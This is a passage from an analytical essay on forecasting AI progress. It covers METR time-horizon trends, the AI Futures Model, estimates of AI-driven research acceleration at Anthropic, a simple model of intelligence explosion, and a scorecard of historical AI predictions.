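$$\log_2\frac{2000}{27} \approx 6.2 \text{ doublings}$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months, until around September 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it takes about 43 months, until mid-2030. The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in about 17 months and pass every finite horizon within three years.

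Measuring the horizon gets harder as it grows. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, people had timed only 5 of the 31 long ones, and METR had to estimate how long the rest would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that one model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 13 months. The November update added longer tasks, partly to deal with this uncertainty.

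A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but it is less of a problem for today's models, because difficulty rises steadily with each doubling above half an hour.

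### Would a long enough horizon mean that machines had surpassed us?

METR's headline figure probably can't show by itself that a model could do a person's job, because it covers self-contained tasks with answers that someone can check. A person who spends 2,000 hours in a job also learns how the organisation works and decides which tasks are worth doing. METR tried to test some of this in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

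The 50% success rate is another limitation. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person 20 hours. People fail too, but an employer comparing the two would need to know how often each fails and how easily somebody would notice.

There is also evidence that horizons are far shorter in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He found that at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

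If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, performance on real work would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark at the present rate, and would improve just as fast. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. That finding is more serious, although it covers only four months.

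Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to score 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short however capable the model was. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which had not published any.

The time horizon is a reasonable measure of how fast AI is improving at one kind of work, but someone still has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding, measured at 80% success, from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change of opinion alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

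### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is meant to connect such measurements to AI's effect on research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model first estimates how much "effective compute" this requires, meaning the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It then simulates how fast effective compute grows, including the effect of AI helping researchers. The later milestones are SAR, which can replace a company's researchers, and TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything.

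The original version used METR's time horizons to set the level for the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that level, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, their preferred method, based on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI.

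A simplified version of the uplift method shows how it works. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That gives

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or May 2028. The weakest number is the current uplift. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. Survey answers like these also provided much of the evidence for how fast uplift was growing.

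The full model gives wider ranges, because each forecaster enters a range of values for every input and then adjusts the result by judgement. These were the three authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
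| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and talk to each other all the time, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

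### METR's report on Anthropic

A much larger revision followed in November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

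Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was only 1.4. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to believe.

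Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is somewhat reassuring that METR took no payment and was free to share its overall conclusions. But the 80% figure, which everything about feedback depends on, is a guess based on evidence the public cannot see.

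A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument step by step:

- Capabilities improve through better software and through more training computation. If computation grows at its old rate, software progress has to more than double for the total to double. If software had supplied half the growth, it would have to go three times as fast. If it had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
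- Software progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, making software progress $x$ times as fast without extra computing power takes $x^2$ times as much work, or four to nine times.
- Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up needed by now at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak, because that figure could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

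Results like this depend on whether one kind of work can replace another. A commenter discussing a model by Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives an extreme case. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and extra code can't replace any of it, then even instant coding would at most double their output.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of attributing four fifths of the extra speed to AI ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

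They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
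| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software can improve itself without extra computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so one error could shift most of the dates in the table.

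The last row needs the most care. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have doubted METR's estimate. They would have started with a 4% chance that the speed-up was real, and evidence five times as likely if it was real as if it wasn't would have raised that to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's figure and concluded that their model had been wrong, though they could not establish why. It is then a little odd to get a date from the few simulations that happened to match that figure. In the typical matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which fits badly with the useless evaluations that models designed for METR. The companies' unreleased models may be better at designing evaluations, but nobody outside the companies can tell. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up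 in May.

After weighing all of this, the update's authors all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

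### When feedback becomes an explosion

Research that goes twice as fast is not yet an intelligence explosion. It becomes one only if feedback outpaces diminishing returns, which Good's argument left open. For a fixed amount of computing power, a simple equation makes this precise:

$$g = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

$A$ is the capability of AI software, $g$ is its growth rate and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in METR's curve) measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

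Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the first doubling of $A$ takes six months. If $\beta$ is 0.3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Something would stop this in practice, but perhaps only after an enormous change. If $\beta$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months. The two cases look much the same for the first year.

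*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) extends this idea to several feedback loops at once. In its models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. A rough calculation from existing data suggested in September that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, although they seemed to be getting stronger.

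METR's report, published two months later, could mean that the loops had become strong enough. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion as well. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

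A new technique can also raise the pace once, without any feedback. In April, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025. One year of fast progress is therefore weak evidence about whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. A pace that kept rising without a comparable rise in computing power would be stronger evidence.

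### Objections and Patel's replies

In September, before publishing the comparison with OpenAI's and Google's data, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that an explosion was not imminent. If models are much less reliable in the messy work of a real laboratory than on benchmarks, the feedback is weaker than the benchmarks suggest.

The economist Alex Imas, working with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind, has a different reason to expect economic change to lag behind improvements in AI. AI agents have improved exponentially while the economy has hardly changed, and Imas thinks this is partly because economists and benchmarks assess single agents, whereas organisations do most of the work. On this view, large economic changes require agents that are good at cooperating as well as at individual skills, and most benchmarks don't measure cooperation yet. The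 argument could apply to research too, because a company's research staff is an organisation and SAR has to replace all of it.

Patel, who argued earlier in 2026 that intelligence alone does not bring power, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers several critics, including Jim, who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says, for example, that a model can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research is a special case because, as in mathematics, a computer can check many of the results. AI that is good at research could then fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting models would also be better at everything else.

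Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that defining the right measure of success is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity after training only on text written before 1700.

The third objection is that AI needs better data, which research on algorithms won't supply. Patel and a Princeton student compared the public training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic examples. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in any other field, so an AI doing this research presumably could too.

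Patel also expects progress on narrow problems to spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it became the design behind today's language models and turned out to be good at generating images too. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

The reply about data is the strongest, because it rests on a measurement. The reply about measures of success is weaker. Researchers can use the tests Patel lists to check whether a finished model is better, but somebody still has to decide which of a thousand ideas deserves an expensive training run, and the result may take weeks. METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations is evidence about this sort of judgement. Wu's economic models also allow for AI that gets steadily better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Transformers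 and reasoning models did spread to other uses, but these two cases don't show that the next improvement will spread too.

### What separates the forecasters

Forecasts from late 2026 use different milestones, so the dates alone can be misleading:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
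| Ege Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | At least even odds by 2028 |

Legg's 2028 date looks close to Kokotajlo's, but it is for Minimal AGI, which only has to do what most people typically can. Legg could be right even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave forecasts for the same event in a conversation published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil traces their disagreement mostly to one assumption, the "software-only singularity", which is the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data for long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. In the equation, this requires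 $\lambda$ to stay larger than $\beta$ while $A$ grows many times over. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher number. Kokotajlo thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that a large acceleration is more likely than not to follow.

This one assumption can change a forecast a lot, even between people who agree about every benchmark result up to mid-2028. In a hypothetical example, two people both give a 70% chance that AI takes over AI research by then. If one gives an 80% chance that an explosion follows quickly and the other gives 25%, their chances of an explosion before 2029 are about 56% and 18%.

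If Erdil's two forecasts are treated as forecasts of the same event, they imply a hazard rate that falls over time. A 20% chance over the next two years is a hazard rate of about 11% a year, but reaching 50% in 2040 then takes only about 4% a year from 2029 onwards. Most forecasters would expect the rate to rise for a technology that keeps improving. A falling rate makes sense if the feedback either takes hold soon or turns out to be too weak, in which case progress has to wait for more computing power, more data and more experience of the real world.

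## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody will know for some years whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, but many older forecasts have reached their deadlines. Enthusiasts and sceptics remind each other of the embarrassing ones.

### Dates that have passed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though by a stricter standard of importance the theorem prediction came true only with the proofs of 2026. The other two predictions are hard to score, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics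 would judge the music or how to count theories.

Most of the other well-known forecasts set broader thresholds. Turing made one in 1950, Simon another in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made two. The table also includes forecasts by Good and Vinge, and a survey of the American public.

| Forecaster | What had to happen | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
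| Turing, 1950 | Average questioners misidentify a computer at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is "the world's chess champion" | 1968 | 29 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer proves "an important new mathematical theorem" | 1968 | At least 28 years late |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Failed, and still not met |
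| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine" | 2000 | Not met; Good called it "more probable than not" |
| Minsky, 1967 | Researchers have "substantially" solved the problem of creating AI | Within "a generation" | Too vague to score |
| Minsky, 1970 | A machine has "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | People have the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Nobody had created it; the means are hard to check |
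| US public, 2018 | Machines beat the median human at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" | 2026, at even odds | Not met |

Turing's forecast is the easiest to score because he specified the test. Computers in 2000 had more memory than he thought necessary but could not hold a convincing conversation. In an experiment published in 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

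Simon's 1965 forecast failed. The forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970 also failed, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Good gave a probability of just over half, which is compatible with one miss. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so that version of his forecast has four years left.

*High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey of 2,000 members of the American public, in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028. Combining the answers with the method from AI Impacts' 2016 survey gives a 50% chance by 2026. No machine met the definition by 2026, if only because economically relevant tasks include plumbing and nursing. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since it gave only even odds.

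AI researchers in 2016 had given 2061, under a stricter definition. The people who ran the public survey doubted that the definitions explained such a large gap, partly because an earlier pilot with another definition had also produced optimistic answers. By 2026 the public had become the more cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that members of the public on LEAP expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, while the experts expected it in 2030.

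### What sceptics said machines would not do

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without general intelligence. That year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat a top professional about nineteen years later.

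In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the prize problems (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published a solution to one of them fifteen months later.

Dreyfus often appears on lists of failed forecasts, somewhat unfairly. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he lost to one in 1967, but he was describing the programs that existed when he wrote.

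Some sceptics were right. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, and no program beat him in a match until 1989. Levy did better than Hofstadter partly because he gave a deadline. A claim that machines will never do something can be proved wrong but not right, so the number of failed "never" claims grows over time, however sensible the sceptics were on average.

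### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous predictions are a bad sample because people remember the ones that now look silly. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, and found 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

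They tested two popular theories about such predictions. One is that people expect AI to arrive just before they would die, in time to save them. This theory failed the test. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of that person's expected death.

The other claim is that AI is always about twenty years away, close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. This claim held up better. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of these (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished expert predictions from amateur ones, or current predictions from failed ones. They thought this was unsurprising, because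 people develop good judgement from quick feedback and AI forecasters get almost none.

The comparison of experts with amateurs turned out to be a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace points out that the public data recorded how each person reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The comparison took the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts, so an AI researcher who gave an argument instead counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the criticism, blamed a misunderstanding between himself and Armstrong about the data, and noted that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

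Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field to produce the two middle columns of this table. The last column comes from the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version that AI Impacts cut to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, surveys and other unsuitable entries.

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
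| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ after all, although some are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. AGI researchers expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

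Some clustering remains, but it is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks. Someone who thinks there is a constant 3% chance of human-level AI each year will give a median estimate of about 23 years away, and will give the same estimate a decade later if it still hasn't been built. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the same general point, that reasonable beliefs about the date can look the same after time has passed.

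It also finds a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in both 1985 and 2005, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. By 2012, only the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1985 have failed. Those predictions average 15 years, while the whole set averages 25. So if forecasting habits don't change, failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest. If the timelines look the same, later forecasters must have given shorter ones than earlier forecasters did, so the match doesn't show that modern forecasters repeat old mistakes.

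Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of the time. The public optimism of that period was therefore real, but it was probably not typical of the field. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and their median answer was 50 years. Michie offered no option between 20 and 50, so the true median could have been lower, but it was clearly not the three to eight years in *Life*.

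People who volunteer a prediction in public also differ from people who answer a survey. Someone who thinks AI is fifty years away has less reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts compared the two for similar groups and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though about half the comparisons showed little difference.

### Underestimating AI on tests

In the 2020s, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating how well AI would do on tests. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH (problems from mathematics contests) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). He recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters had considered scores as high as the first year's results very unlikely. He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues add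 that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
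| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, but the superforecasters also considered the other three results unlikely. The four errors are closer to one big mistake than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated large language models in 2022 was likely to be too low on all four. All the models that reached gold at the Olympiad in 2025 failed the sixth problem, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got a perfect score the next summer.

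The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount. On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

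LEAP's early results look similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks, before the forecasts were published. However, a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

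The forecast of METR's time horizon had a firmer basis but was probably too low. METR's 80% horizon is the time a person would need for the longest task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In less than three weeks, the horizon had grown by 84% of what the experts expected in eight months. Judging by METR's 50% horizon, the 80% horizon of the best public models was probably close to seven hours by November, about double the forecast.

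It would be wrong to conclude that everyone always underestimates AI. An analysis by Open Philanthropy pooled the questions from a tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no bias in either direction, though the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. In the AI Digest survey of 421 people about progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close on several benchmarks and missed in both directions elsewhere:

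| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

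These respondents were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, since half expected HLMI by 2030, but they still got the revenue wrong by almost a factor of two.

### Forecasts of AI mathematics

Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%.

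Forecasters who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. Those who gave low numbers tended to ignore or dismiss company statements, and argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce.

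On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof and a version that a computer can check. Hassabis's forecast was off by about two months and wrong about the company. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set its system to work on all six open Millennium problems a week earlier. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

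LEAP's 10% forecast for 2027 will probably count as too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question resolves only when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. No proof from 2026 can therefore qualify by the end of 2027. The wait was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier.

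Mayland read the rules and gave 2%. His Brier score will be 0.0004, against 0.01 for the median expert. If the question had been whether a correct proof would exist by then, the same answers would have scored 0.96 and 0.81, and Mayland would have done worse than the panel. His longer forecasts, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, show that he was more optimistic about the mathematics than most of the panel, which automatic scoring of the 2027 question would not capture.

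On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 people had forecast when an AI "operating independently" would solve one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, with about a 26% chance before 2030. Whether OpenAI's proof counts as independent could be disputed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result was controversial. The Pioneer reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using AI from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

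The Riemann hypothesis was harder to forecast. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it needed an insight and not just a lot of work. They added that, given its age, it would probably not be solved soon. Just before Alpöge and Claude's proof in 2026, the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz, who reports these figures, warns that many people on the site rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The timeline in Alpöge's letter runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November, so even someone who followed every announcement had less than six weeks' warning.

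Claude's forecast was no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its estimate did not account for the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

After the proof, traders moved sharply the other way. In about a week, they pushed a prediction market's probability that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. To justify that jump, the week's news would have to be about 19 times as likely if the problem was going to be settled by then as if it wasn't, because the odds rose from 1:19 to about 1:1. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

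### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains dozens of checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 50% means that events moved half as fast as in the scenario.

Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this estimate to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. They were grading their own work, but they published the data behind the numerical grades.

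Results for individual metrics varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, only slightly above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central run of the original model, but at 66% when measured against the graph published with it, which contained an error.

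The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. In February, averaging over individual predictions already gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse indicator.

To see what the grade means for later dates, one can stretch the scenario. It had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was 21 to 33 months after publication:

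$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

At 75% of the pace, this would take 28 to 44 months, which means it would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 65%, which gave late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Nine months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them by suggesting faster progress than they had expected.

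At a pace of 65%, events take just over 1.5 times as long as in the scenario, which is a substantial error. A forecast that everything would take twice as long as in the scenario would have been slightly closer. At 75%, events take about 1.3 times as long, and the scenario would have been closer.

### Do errors about tests carry over to the bigger question?

It is tempting to reason that if experts keep underestimating benchmarks, they must be underestimating HLMI too. That depends on what they thought the remaining obstacles were. Suppose someone expected HLMI in twenty years, with ten years for AI to master tasks that a computer can check and another ten for everything else. Then AI masters the checkable tasks in three years:

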